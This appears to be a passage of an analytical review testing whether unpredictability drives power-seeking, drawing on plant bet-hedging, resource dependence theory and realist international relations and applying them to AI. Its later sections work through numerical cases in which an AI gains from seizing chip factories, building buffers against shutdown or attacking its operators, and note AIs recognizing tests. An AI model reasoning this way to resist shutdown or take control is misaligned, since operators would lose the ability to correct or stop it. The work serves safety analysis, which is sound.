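The Desert Laboratory in Arizona has 21 years of records of annual plants on Tumamoc Hill. The plants' reproduction varies from year to year with rainfall, much more in some species than in others. As the theory predicts, a smaller fraction of seeds germinates in the more sensitive species. In 2014, Gremer and Venable asked which germination fractions would be best for each species. They showed that low germination was adaptive in species whose seeds survived well in the soil and whose success above ground varied a lot, according to *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns* (Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues, 2023).

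Siegmund and colleagues got a much less clear result when they compared 20 Californian populations of a single species, the wildflower *Clarkia xantiana*. They used 15 years of counts of seedlings, fruits and seeds, and measured seed survival and germination in three rounds of experiments with seeds buried in mesh bags. Some populations had survived only as seeds for up to four years in a row. But delayed germination increased long-term growth in just 7 of the 20, and the best germination fractions were two to five times those observed. Populations that faced more risk above ground did not keep more seeds dormant. Bet-hedging may partly explain dormancy in this species, but something else must also be keeping so many seeds in the soil.

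Field studies can't easily show that unpredictability caused a trait to evolve. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment that came closer. The researchers started 12 lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from a strain that showed no visible switching between forms. In each round, they grew every line in broth for three days, then spread the cells on plates. They discarded every colony that looked like the round's founder and picked one colony of a new type to start the next round. The rounds alternated between still and shaken broth.

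At first, each new type arose by mutation. In the ninth round, two of the 12 lines produced bacteria that switched at random between two forms, one of which had a thick capsule around most of its cells. A single colony of either form gave rise to both, so the researchers always had a new type to pick. One of the switching strains had acquired nine mutations. The last was enough to cause switching even in the original strain, but it could spread only because earlier mutations had made its immediate ancestor less fit.

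The design imitated an immune system, which tends to detect and destroy whichever type of bacterium has become common. In later simulations, switching could spread even if the alternative forms were poorly suited to their surroundings, because being different was enough to escape removal. Rainey and colleagues still call firm experimental evidence of bet-hedging "remarkably scant", and two lines out of 12 is a small number. The experiment shows that hedging can evolve quickly under harsh and rather unusual conditions.

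### When each strategy evolves

In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) simulated populations of 5,000 animals that needed the right amount of insulation for the temperature. Each animal lived for five time steps and received a cue about the coming temperature. Its genes determined whether it used the cue, whether it could adjust its insulation after development, and whether it chose at random between two types of insulation. Botero and colleagues varied the reliability of the cue and the speed of the temperature cycle, and ran each combination 100 times for 50,000 generations.

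| Cue | Speed of change | What usually evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Within a lifetime | Plasticity throughout life |
| Reliable | Over several generations | Plasticity during development only |
| Unreliable | Within a lifetime | Conservative bet-hedging, with insulation for the average temperature |
| Unreliable | Over a few generations | Diversified bet-hedging, with a mix of heavy and light insulation |
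| Unreliable | Over very many generations | Slow genetic change that follows the temperature |

The animals' ability to anticipate the temperature mattered more than whether it varied randomly or in a regular cycle. When Botero and colleagues increased the fitness penalty for plasticity, plasticity was worthwhile only with a more reliable cue.

Populations often died out when conditions moved from one row of the table to another. In one set of runs, where the temperature completed one cycle per generation, Botero and colleagues lowered the reliability of the cue from 0.3 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plastic animals kept following the cue even though it was no longer worth it, and most populations went extinct before mutations could produce a hedging strategy. Flexibility that depends on information can therefore be dangerous when the information becomes less reliable.

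### Variability selection and human evolution

The anthropologist Richard Potts has proposed that an unstable climate made our ancestors adaptable, a process he calls variability selection. Older theories linked human traits to one particular setting. *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution* describes one of these, the savannah hypothesis, which held that our ancestors came down from the trees and began walking upright as an adaptation to open grassland. Potts instead argues that versatile individuals could do worse than specialists in any one habitat and still outcompete them over many generations, because the habitat kept changing.

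*Alternating high and low climate variability* (Potts and Faith, 2015) used changes in the earth's orbit to predict when the East African climate was unstable over the past five million years. It identified eight eras of high variability, each lasting more than 192,000 years. Dust and mud from the sea floor, together with sediments from five African basins, broadly fitted the prediction. New kinds of tools, migrations, and the first and last known appearances of human ancestors and their relatives fell in these eras more often than chance would explain. Pollen from a site in China showed that early toolmakers there lived among very varied habitats, as one would expect of an adaptable species.

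Cohen, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Plio-Pleistocene environmental variability in Africa and its implications for mammalian evolution*, point out that evidence of this kind can misdate the origin of a species, because gaps in the fossil record mean that the oldest known fossil is rarely as old as the species. They estimated these gaps for large plant-eating mammals in eastern Africa over the past 3.75 million years, and compared the corrected rates of speciation and extinction with measures of environmental variability. Their 30 regional correlations averaged −0.09, and none was statistically significant.

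This is good evidence against the claim that unstable climates sped up the formation and loss of species in general, but weaker evidence against Potts's original idea, which concerned species' traits. Cohen and colleagues had only 14 time intervals of 250,000 years each, and they acknowledge that faster climate swings may have mattered or that existing species may have changed without splitting into new ones.

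Evidence from living primates is also mixed. *Environmental variability supports chimpanzee behavioural diversity* describes an earlier study that linked a variable climate to more innovation, and a replication with more species that did not find this link.

The volume of the human braincase roughly doubled over about two million years, with pauses and reversals. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) argue that a problem of fixed size can't explain such prolonged change, so they look for problems that grew because of our ancestors' own responses to them. They favour their own explanation, based on a decline in prey size. Their argument raises a different difficulty for variability selection, which they list as another candidate, because it is hard to see how early humans' adaptability could have made the climate more variable.

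### How far the analogy extends to AI

In Cohen's problem, a germinating seed leaves two seeds on average, while a dormant seed leaves only itself. Dormancy therefore lowers a seed's average success, but it evolves because selection acts on lineages over many years. Training an AI for average performance may never produce the caution that a run of shared bad years produces in plants, because failing one task doesn't wipe out the gains from the others. An AI with many copies would be more like a plant if one event, such as a change in the law, could shut them all down.

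The biological evidence also gives only partial support to premise 2, the claim that poor foresight makes adaptable assets more valuable. Suppose each germinating seed left three seeds in a good year and one in a bad year, instead of four and none. The average would still be two, but the best strategy would be for every seed to germinate, and the population would grow by a factor of 1.73 a year. With four and none, it is best to hold two thirds of the seeds in reserve, and the growth factor falls to 1.15. Greater uncertainty increases the share of seeds held back but leaves the plant with fewer seeds in total.

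Flexibility also doesn't imply control over others. Dormant seeds and hibernating animals don't control the weather they survive. In Levinstein and Rushing's terms, these organisms have something like goal-robust power without resource control. Most adaptable species don't dominate their habitats. Humans came to dominate most of theirs, but if adaptability helped, so did tools, language and cooperation. The bacteria suggest a different concern, which is that an AI whose copies varied at random might be harder for people to detect and remove. That would weaken human control even if the AI had few resources.

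A single agent can still have reason to maximize the geometric mean of its returns. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* compares dormant seeds to an investor's diversified portfolio. Suppose an AI has $100, and every year it can stake any share of its money on a venture that returns either four times the stake or nothing, with equal probability. This has the same structure as the seed problem, and the AI's money grows fastest in the long run if it stakes a third of it each year. Gamblers call this rule for choosing the stake the Kelly criterion.

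The rule applies because gains compound and ruin is permanent. If the AI instead received a new $100 every year and had to hand over whatever it made, its results would add rather than multiply, and it would earn the most on average by staking everything. The rule also depends on how the AI values large fortunes. Even if gains compounded, an AI that cared only about its average wealth after 20 years would stake everything, because that gives an average of about $105 million, compared with about $32,000 for staking a third, even though it would almost certainly end up with nothing. The geometric mean is exactly the right measure for an agent with logarithmic utility, like the prudent saver who earned either 150 or 50.

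The strategy with the fastest long-run growth may not be the safest. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* finds that a lineage's chance of survival also depends on how much its growth varies. Suppose an AI has $100 and stakes a third of its money each year. If it lost its stake six years in a row, it would have less than $9. If it staked a tenth instead, it would still have $53 after the same losses, although in the long run its money would grow by a factor of only about 1.08 a year. An AI that needed at least $10 to keep running would have good reason to accept the slower growth until it had more money.

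## Organizations that seek control over what they depend on

Companies and hospitals get much of their trouble from other organizations, such as a supplier that raises its prices or a government that withdraws a licence. Unlike desert plants, they can often act on the source of the trouble as well as prepare for it. Resource dependence theory describes how they do this, and it matters for AI because it links uncertainty to control over resources.

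### Roots of the theory

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), James Thompson argued that organizations try to protect their core, such as a production line or an operating theatre, from outside disturbance. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists the defences Thompson described. Managers surround the core with buffers, such as a steelworks's stockpile of ore. They smooth out supply and demand, for example by selling electricity more cheaply at night. They try to forecast the changes they can't smooth, and if all this fails they ration, as a crowded hospital does when it treats urgent cases first. Thompson also proposed that organizations try to minimize the power of others.

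His idea of power came from Emerson, who had argued in 1962 that one party's power over another comes from the other's dependence on it. A has power over B if A controls something that B values and can't get elsewhere. Two parties can also have power over each other. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors depended on Fisher because nobody else could supply enough car bodies, and Fisher depended on General Motors because it had no other customer of that size.

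Pfeffer and Salancik built the theory on these ideas in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organization is surrounded by other organizations with their own aims, and that whoever controls something it can't do without can constrain it. They also drew on Richard Cyert and James March, who in 1963 had described firms as collections of groups with competing interests. Managers therefore have to satisfy outsiders who want different things, while groups inside the organization disagree about how to do it.

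### Ways to gain control

Davis and Cobb arrange the responses from least to most binding. A company can find a second supplier, or grow so large that others would step in to keep it from failing. It can join a trade association, form an alliance, or set up a joint venture, a new business it co-owns with another firm. It can offer a board seat to someone from an organization it depends on, giving that organization a say in the company's decisions in return for support. The most binding response is a merger. Buying a supplier ends the company's dependence on it, buying a competitor reduces the uncertainty that comes from competition, and buying an unrelated business makes the company less dependent on any one partner.

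Managers who can't change their partners may try to change the rules they operate under. Davis and Cobb describe a Michigan real estate firm that faced an unwanted out-of-state takeover bid and persuaded the state legislature to pass a law blocking it. Boards can also replace a chief executive with someone better able to deal with the outsiders who matter most. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich explain in *More than a Metaphor* (2013) that, in the theory, the groups best at managing a company's most pressing dependencies gain the most power inside it. An AI system that became the best at this might gain influence the same way without seeking it.

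### When a buffer takes power away from someone

General Motors could have protected itself from a fire at Fisher's factory by keeping a large stock of car bodies, and Fisher would still have been free to choose its customers. Buying Fisher would have ended that freedom. If uncertainty led agents only to build buffers, such as a stock of parts or the cash that households and firms hold, it would often give them no reason to reduce anyone else's control, and premise 5 would fail.

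But by Emerson's definition, some buffers reduce other people's power. A railway that stores fuel before a strike can hold out longer, so the strikers have less power over it, even though the railway has taken nothing from them. An AI with two days of battery power can survive a storm, and its operators can still stop it by cutting off the electricity and waiting. If it had its own solar farm and ten years of spare parts, they could no longer stop it that way. A buffer against accidents can be harmless, but it may also protect the AI from a decision that people are entitled to make.

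### What the merger studies found

The best-known line of evidence begins with Pfeffer's *Merger as a response to organizational interdependence* (1972), which found that companies tended to merge with companies in industries they traded with heavily, as one would expect if managers were trying to absorb the companies they depended on. Finkelstein's *Interindustry merger patterns and resource dependence* (1997) repeated the study with more precise methods on nearly the same data. The effect was still statistically significant, but it explained much less of the merger pattern than Pfeffer had thought.

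The early studies also compared whole industries, and a pattern among groups may not hold for their members. Davis and Cobb illustrate this with the 2008 American presidential election. More than 90% of Black voters chose Barack Obama, but states with a larger share of Black residents gave him, if anything, a slightly smaller share of their votes. They also point out that Pfeffer and Salancik reported a pattern in how often competitors shared directors, although American law has banned the practice since 1914. The data probably counted some firms as competitors that were not, since the chemicals category included DuPont, the drug company Merck and the cosmetics company Avon.

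Transaction-cost economics offers a different explanation for the same mergers. Suppose a supplier builds a $10 million production line that is useful to only one customer. Once the line is running, the customer can demand a lower price because the supplier has nowhere else to sell. Economists call this hold-up. Ahern and Harford (2014) explain that the problem gets worse as uncertainty and specialized investments increase, and that two firms may merge to avoid it. They found more mergers between industries with stronger customer–supplier links, after controlling for the industries' size, returns and concentration. Both theories predict this pattern, so it can't be used to determine whether managers wanted power or just lower costs.

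### Who is able to absorb whom

In 2005, Casciaro and Piskorski argued that the original theory had confused mutual dependence, which is how much two parties need each other in total, with power imbalance, which is how much more one needs the other. They studied mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000, and found that mutual dependence was a key driver of mergers while power imbalance was an obstacle. According to Gulati and Sytch's (2007) summary of their explanation, the weaker firm has a motive to absorb the stronger one in both cases, but it is better able to overcome the other's resistance when both need each other.

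The table applies this to an AI at three imaginary stages, with dependence rated from 0 to 10.

| Stage | AI's dependence on people | People's dependence on the AI | Mutual dependence | Power imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 9 | 1 | 10 | 8 in people's favour |
| AI that runs much of the economy | 9 | 8 | 17 | 1 in people's favour |
| AI that can maintain itself | 2 | 8 | 10 | 6 in the AI's favour |

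At the first stage, the new AI system has the clearest motive to gain control over its operators, but they can easily refuse it. At the second stage, it still needs them, and refusing has become much harder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organization could keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI, yet find this very hard to do because the organization has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems and staff who can still do the work would make switching it off easier. At the third stage, the AI has less reason to control its suppliers, but also less reason to care what happens to them.

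The comparison with mergers is limited because a merger usually requires the consent of both firms' owners. A stronger firm can therefore block a merger by declining, but an AI that could steal or deceive might not need anyone's consent.

### Control does not always bring freedom

The broadest evidence comes from *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens, 2013), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 147 earlier studies. It estimates how strongly dependence, organizations' responses to it and autonomy are related, controlling for firms' size, age and earlier ties. Autonomy here means an organization's freedom to use its own resources without satisfying outsiders. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

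| Response | Link from dependence to the response | Link from the response to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Making the resource in-house | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Merger or acquisition | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Shared directors | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Alliance | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Joint venture | 0.07 | −0.01 |

Firms that depend more on others use all five responses more, but the effects are small. Before these adjustments, the strongest correlation between dependence and any response was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between firms. Drees and Heugens note that transaction-cost theory does no better. They also found that mutual dependence and power imbalance had the same average correlation with the responses, 0.10. This doesn't necessarily contradict Casciaro and Piskorski, who studied only mergers, since a weak firm that can't buy its supplier may still be able to form an alliance or make the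 product itself.

Ownership, the strongest form of control, brought no clear gain in autonomy. Drees and Heugens explain that a merger or joint venture ties up money that the company can't easily get back, whereas the company can leave an alliance. This resembles the irreversibility effect. Making the resource in-house, which they treat as a kind of buffering, had the strongest link with dependence. It frees the company from its supplier's power without a takeover. Similarly, an AI that learned to make its own chips would take nothing from the chip makers, but people could no longer stop it by refusing to sell it chips.

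The main weakness of this evidence for the argument about AI is that Drees and Heugens measured dependence rather than unpredictability. A company that knew exactly when its only supplier would exploit it would still have a reason to buy that supplier. The results therefore support the claim that dependent agents seek some control over their circumstances, but they provide little evidence about premise 2.

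### Uncertainty about needs and uncertainty about partners

When the future is uncertain, a firm has a reason to own its supplier, because the supplier could otherwise exploit the firm's dependence on it (hold-up). It also has a reason not to, because a merger is expensive to reverse. Which reason is stronger depends on what the firm is unsure of. If it doesn't know which materials it will need in five years, an alliance lets it change partners. Ownership is more attractive if the firm knows it will need a certain supplier but can't tell whether that supplier will treat it fairly.

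Evidence on firms' choices fits this only loosely. Wry and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Christine Beckman and others, in which firms deepened their existing ties when their whole industry faced the same constraints, and looked for new partners when only they had the problem. Schildt, Laamanen and Keil (2010), in *Mergers and acquisitions as a response to intra-industry dependence*, found that firms with overlapping technology were more likely to merge, but less so if they already had alliances. An alliance may therefore partly substitute for a merger. Davis and Cobb report that alliances and outsourcing have largely replaced buying suppliers in the United States, but they attribute this to pressure from shareholders, not to uncertainty.

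Restricting one way of managing dependence may also lead firms to use others. Drees and Heugens found that after the United States tightened its merger guidelines in 1992, dependence became more closely linked to alliances, joint ventures and shared directors. They describe companies as fleeing from mergers, but this is an overstatement because they found no clear fall in mergers.

### What an AI depends on

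An AI needs electricity, chips, maintenance and permission to run, and these call for different responses. Electricity is the easiest to protect against interruption, because an AI can have batteries and several suppliers. Chips are harder to secure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes how the most capable systems rely on chips that come mostly from one company and are made by another dominant company, using equipment from still others. Seizing one factory would be of little use if its suppliers stopped delivering. This dependence would shrink if capable AI came to need much less computing power.

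*How to Count AIs* (2026) treats permission as a resource too, since an AI that isn't allowed to do something is less able to reach its goals. An AI can't stockpile permission the way it can electricity, and usually only one government can grant it. Political action fits this case best of the methods Pfeffer and Salancik describe, so permission is the dependence most likely to bring an AI into conflict with human control. Running copies in several countries would work like having a second supplier, but it would also weaken each government's power to shut the AI down.

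### When suppliers are worth keeping prosperous

Suppose independent chip makers supply an AI with 100 chips a year, and there is a 20% chance that they will stop next year. If the AI leaves them alone, it can expect 80 chips on average. If it tries to seize the factories, it has an 80% chance of success, but output falls to 70 because some engineers leave, so it can expect 56. If it instead spends the equivalent of 5 chips on a long contract that halves the risk of a cut-off, it can expect 85. Trying to seize the factories is better than leaving the chip makers alone only if the risk of a cut-off is above 44%.

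If the AI could do the engineers' work, output wouldn't fall after it seized the chip makers, and the attempt would be worth 80, the same as leaving them alone. The AI that Levinstein and Rushing describe has the strongest reason to protect an economy that can keep making chips while it can't run that economy itself.

An AI with more bargaining power than its partners could still end up worse off by demanding too much. Piskorski and Casciaro argue that when two parties depend heavily on each other, unfair terms make the weaker one trade less. For example, equal partners who split a gain of 100 get 50 each, but if reduced trade shrinks the gain to 60, a dominant partner that takes 70% gets only 42. American industries' profits from 1977 to 1992 supported their prediction. Third parties may react as well. *Resource dependence dynamics* (2015) found that when advertising agencies merged, their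 shared clients responded. Similarly, an AI that gained control of one supplier might alarm its other partners.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model what happens when AIs rely on people for repairs. Systems that share the same software can all fail at once, and people then prefer to restore those that have helped them. Helping people slows an AI family's growth in normal times but protects it when it fails, much as dormant seeds protect a plant. In one case, failures occur in 5% of periods, helping reduces a system's growth by a tenth, and people correctly recognize helpful systems 95% of the time. Each unit of growth a system gives up to help people then brings nine units of extra repair.

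If self-repair yields fewer than nine units for the same resources, selection favours families in which about 45% of systems help people. If it yields more than nine, the share drops to zero. The change is abrupt because the two kinds of protection serve the same purpose, so the fastest-growing families put everything into whichever yields more for the same resources.

Lo and Zhao also prove that AIs that can't repair themselves at all can't drive people to extinction in their model. As the human population shrinks, fewer people are left to make repairs, so the AI population shrinks too and does less harm. But this result doesn't guarantee that people will do well. The model is about natural selection, and its AIs don't plan. An AI that planned might protect the few thousand people who could repair it and neglect everyone else, or start learning to repair itself long before it stopped helping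 people.

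## States that cannot know each other's intentions

A country invaded by its neighbour has no authority to turn to that is comparable to the courts a cheated company can use, and it can rarely be sure in advance what the neighbour is planning. Some scholars of international relations, known as realists, argue that this leads countries to compete for power even when none of them wants a war. Their theory is probably the closest parallel in human affairs to the idea that an AI might seek power because it can't predict what others will do. But realists disagree about how much power a state in this position should seek, and an AI's position is only partly like a state's.

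### Five assumptions about great powers

The political scientist John Mearsheimer set out a theory called offensive realism in his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, lists its five assumptions:

- The international system is anarchic, meaning that no government stands above the states.
- Great powers have some ability to attack one another.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions.
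- Survival is every state's main goal.
- States act rationally.

Mearsheimer concludes that great powers will look for chances to gain power at one another's expense. Only a hegemon, the sole great power in its region, will be satisfied with what it has.

A threatened state has no world government to ask for protection, which Mearsheimer calls the "911 problem", after the American emergency number. States also have the means to attack one another, without which their hostility would be harmless. They fear attack because they want to survive, and because they are rational, they base their policies on that fear.

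States fear each other because they are uncertain about each other's intentions. In an interview published as *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer criticizes another leading realist, Kenneth Waltz, for trying to derive competition from only anarchy and the wish to survive. If every state wanted only to survive, and all of them knew it, none would have a reason to arm.

The uncertainty doesn't have to be large, because people worry about unlikely events if the consequences are terrible enough, as Mearsheimer (2025) points out in *War and International Politics*. Intentions can also change quickly. In 1945 the United States and China were allies against Japan, and within five years the United States was on Japan's side against China. A state that waits to learn its neighbours' future intentions may therefore never learn them. In this theory, power is valuable more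 as a buffer than as an option, since a buffer helps even if the uncertainty never resolves.

Uncertainty about other states' intentions doesn't by itself imply that a state should get as much power as it can. Snyder argues that Mearsheimer also needs an unstated assumption, that great powers value security very highly compared with everything else they want. Waltz thinks a sensible state stops once it has an appropriate amount of power. Mearsheimer replies that nobody can tell what amount is appropriate, or whether it will still be enough in twenty years, so a state should aim for a surplus. This argues directly from unpredictability to power, but it justifies a safety margin, not necessarily an unlimited one. Mearsheimer himself weighs the downsides. In the 2006 interview, he explains that although nobody could be sure what a nuclear-armed Iraq would do, he had preferred containing Iraq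 to invading it because he expected the war to be a disaster.

### Why gaining power can make a state less safe

Waltz belongs to a rival school, defensive realism, which holds that a state that gains too much power frightens others into uniting against it. Realists call this balancing. Suppose a state cares only about survival and can hold 25%, 40% or 60% of its region's military power. If no coalition forms against it, the state's chances of surviving the next fifty years are 80%, 90% and 97%. If a coalition forms, the state's chance is 50%, whatever its share of power. The table compares rivals who unite readily with rivals who seldom do.

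| Share of power | Chance of a coalition, ready rivals | Chance of survival | Chance of a coalition, reluctant rivals | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 40% | 10% | 86% | 5% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 10% | 92% |

The state should stop at 40% if its rivals would readily unite against it, and take all it can if they wouldn't. Both schools can therefore be right about a rational state that wants only to survive. They disagree mainly about how other states react.

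Mearsheimer tested his theory on the histories of six great powers. Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union kept looking for chances to expand, and became more aggressive as they grew stronger. Britain and the United States did not try to conquer Europe at the height of their power, which he attributes to the difficulty of moving armies across water. Snyder objects that the first four are among the most aggressive states Mearsheimer could have picked, and that they may have wanted wealth or prestige more than safety. He also complains that the theory cannot be refuted if every state that holds back is counted as biding its time.

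Mearsheimer also examined five cases in which states faced a rising power. Balancing coalitions formed in four of them, but often late, because states preferred to leave the rising power to others, which he calls buck-passing. France and Austria each let the other face Prussia alone, and Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped another country would contain Germany. This is fairly good evidence that states do balance against rising powers, but not reliably. The cases differ in too many other ways to show how much of any state's expansion was due to uncertainty.

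### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how states that are content with what they have can still end up threatening one another. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but the navy Britain built to protect its shipping could also raid any country with a coast.

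Suppose two states would both like to disarm. If both do, each gets 10. A state that arms while the other disarms gets 8, and if both arm, each gets 4. A state that disarms while the other arms gets −20. If p is the probability that the other state will disarm, disarming is the better choice only if

10p − 20(1 − p) > 8p + 4(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 92%. Both states prefer peace to any advantage they could gain by arming alone, yet a 10% doubt about the other is enough to make them arm. If good fortifications raised the worst outcome from −20 to 0, each state would need to be only 67% sure of the other.

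Jervis argues that the security dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | States threaten one another, but all can be fairly safe |
| Preparations look different | Peaceful states can show restraint, but aggression may pay | Safest: aggressors give themselves away |

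Beliefs about these conditions can matter more than the facts. In 1914 most European leaders thought whoever attacked first would win quickly, so each had a reason to hurry. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

He uses nuclear weapons as his example of preparations that look different. Accurate land-based missiles can retaliate against cities, but they can also destroy the other side's missiles before launch. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they could not help find enemy submarines. If both sides relied on submarine missiles, each could build more without weakening the other's ability to retaliate.

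### Whether states can reveal their intentions

Defensive realists such as Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd think states can reduce their uncertainty about each other. Kydd studies costly signals, which are gestures that require a sacrifice a peaceful state would accept but an aggressor would find too great. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its neighbour is peaceful. The neighbour then disbands the tank divisions it would need for a surprise attack. If a peaceful state would do this 80% of the time and an aggressor 10% of the time, the chance that the neighbour is peaceful rises to 89%. A speech about peace would not change the estimate, because an aggressor would be just as likely to give one.

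Signals of this kind can be hard to send. If defending is much easier than attacking, even aggressors buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, concludes that states can show their motives without endangering themselves only if offensive and defensive forces look different and neither attacking nor defending has the advantage.

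Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends. Kydd, Glaser and two other scholars disputed this in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato examined cases that historians had described as mutual trust, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He found mistrust and a struggle for advantage in all of them.

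The two sides are partly talking about different times, because a signal can be strong evidence of a state's current intentions but weak evidence of its intentions a decade later. In the example, the signal raised confidence that the neighbour is peaceful to 89%. If there is a 5% chance each year that a peaceful government gives way to an aggressive one, and aggressive ones never become peaceful, the chance that the neighbour will be peaceful in ten years is 53%. But states can cooperate without certainty if they are confident enough to make cooperation the better choice, so Rosato's finding that mistrust persisted doesn't show that signals were useless.

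The end of the Cold War doesn't settle whether states can know each other's intentions. Mearsheimer's interviewers argued that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gradually convinced the West of his good intentions by cutting the forces needed for a surprise attack. Mearsheimer answered that the West relaxed because the Soviet Union was collapsing. Soviet intentions and capabilities changed at nearly the same time, so either explanation fits.

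### Humans and AI as rivals

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a possible security dilemma in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. People might have to act before the AI became too capable, and the AI might have to act before they did. Either could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

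Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on the AI's side of this. An AI earns 1 unit of reward at each step, counts each step for 99% as much as the one before, and faces a 1% chance of permanent shutdown at every step. Staying under human control is worth

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.

Seizing control removes the danger but uses up C units, so it is worth 99 − C. The AI should therefore seize control if C is less than about 49.

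This result depends heavily on Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If the cost is 20 and a failed attempt leads to permanent shutdown, the attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is above 71%. In most situations that worry people now, an AI would have no basis for such confidence.

Saklakov also proves that no stable peace is possible if the AI would lose nothing by attacking, because people would foresee the attack and try to shut it down. The proof assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. The conflict comes from opposed interests, so it isn't a security dilemma in Jervis's sense. Snyder makes the same point about the great powers in Mearsheimer's theory, which correctly suspect each other of being aggressive.

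A small change to the model shows how uncertainty about intentions can give an AI a reason to attack. Suppose a takeover would certainly succeed but would reduce the AI's payoff by 20, leaving it worth 79. The AI's operators are equally likely to be tolerant, in which case they never shut it down, or nervous, in which case they shut it down with a probability of 2% per step. Leaving the operators in control is worth 100 if they are tolerant and about 34 if they are nervous, for an average of 67. Because this is less than 79, the AI would attack even tolerant operators, though it would have left them alone if it had known they were tolerant.

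### Law, inspection and copies

An AI that runs on a company's computers is under authority, unlike a state in anarchy. Its operators can switch it off, and they are subject to courts and police. But this authority may not protect the AI. Its operators would probably step in if another AI threatened it, but it has nobody to call if the operators themselves are the threat. In one respect this is worse than a state's position, because the AI lives under a government without a citizen's protection. Living under that government also leaves it much less able to arm than a state.

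Law would also redirect the motive for power instead of removing it. Mearsheimer describes how factions within a state compete to control the institutions that write the rules, and how those with more resources tend to win. A law-abiding AI could compete the same way. Rendall and colleagues consider a more extreme possibility, in which a superintelligent AI escapes human control and becomes the authority above everyone else.

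Mearsheimer would probably reject the comparison. In the 2006 interview he refuses to apply his theory to the terrorist group Al-Qaeda because it isn't a state. He adds that such a group still has to live in some state's territory and watch how governments react. An AI that needs data centres also has to operate in some state's territory and watch how governments react.

People can inspect an AI's intentions in ways that no state can inspect another's. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that security analysts could test captured AI agents to find out when they would choose to do damage. Developers can also test their own systems by running a copy through thousands of invented situations. However, Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Passing a test that the AI recognizes,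 like giving a speech about peace, is weak evidence of good intentions, because a hostile actor could do it as easily as a friendly one.

Inspection also mainly helps people predict what the AI would do, but premise 2 concerns what the AI can't foresee. The AI can't run copies of its operators to see how they would act. It might read their policies and past decisions, but a new chief executive or government could reverse those policies. Operators could send the AI a costly signal, for example by giving an outside body a copy of it to preserve in case they shut it down. This would also reduce what the AI had to lose by trusting them, much as fortifications reduce what a state risks by disarming.

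The AI would find it harder to reassure people, because the backups and reserves that protect it from accidents can also protect it from shutdown. This puts the AI in the top row of Jervis's table, where observers can't tell a cautious system from an aggressive one by what it acquires.

Copies of one AI should find it easier than states do to trust each other. They start with the same weights, the numbers that determine how an AI behaves, so each can predict the others far better than one government can predict another. If their goal is to calculate digits of pi, each copy has little reason to care which of them controls the computers. But if each copy cares about its own survival, they are rivals with equal abilities. Copies may also diverge as they receive different instructions or further training, and one may be unable to tell a real copy from an impostor. Copies that do trust each other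 have less reason to arm against each other and can more easily cooperate against people.

AIs with different developers would be in a position more like that of states. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to want AI that serves their own interests, and expect systems that don't put power first to lose influence to those that do. If so, competition would select for power-seeking even if no individual AI concluded that it should seek power.

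### Whether people would unite against a growing AI

A far-sighted AI would have good reason to stay small if people reliably balanced against any AI that accumulated too much power, but the historical record gives only modest support for expecting them to. A government that could restrict a powerful AI might prefer to leave that burden to another government, as France and Austria did with Prussia. Governments also fear one another. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) assumes that states put their own security first, and argues that a race to build superintelligent AI would still defeat its purpose. During such a race, each country would be reluctant to restrain its own systems.

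People might also fail to notice the growth. Jervis's peaceful states can count each other's ships, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Defence planners may also overlook it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls self-directed AI a blind spot because traditional planning concentrates on human opponents, both state and non-state.

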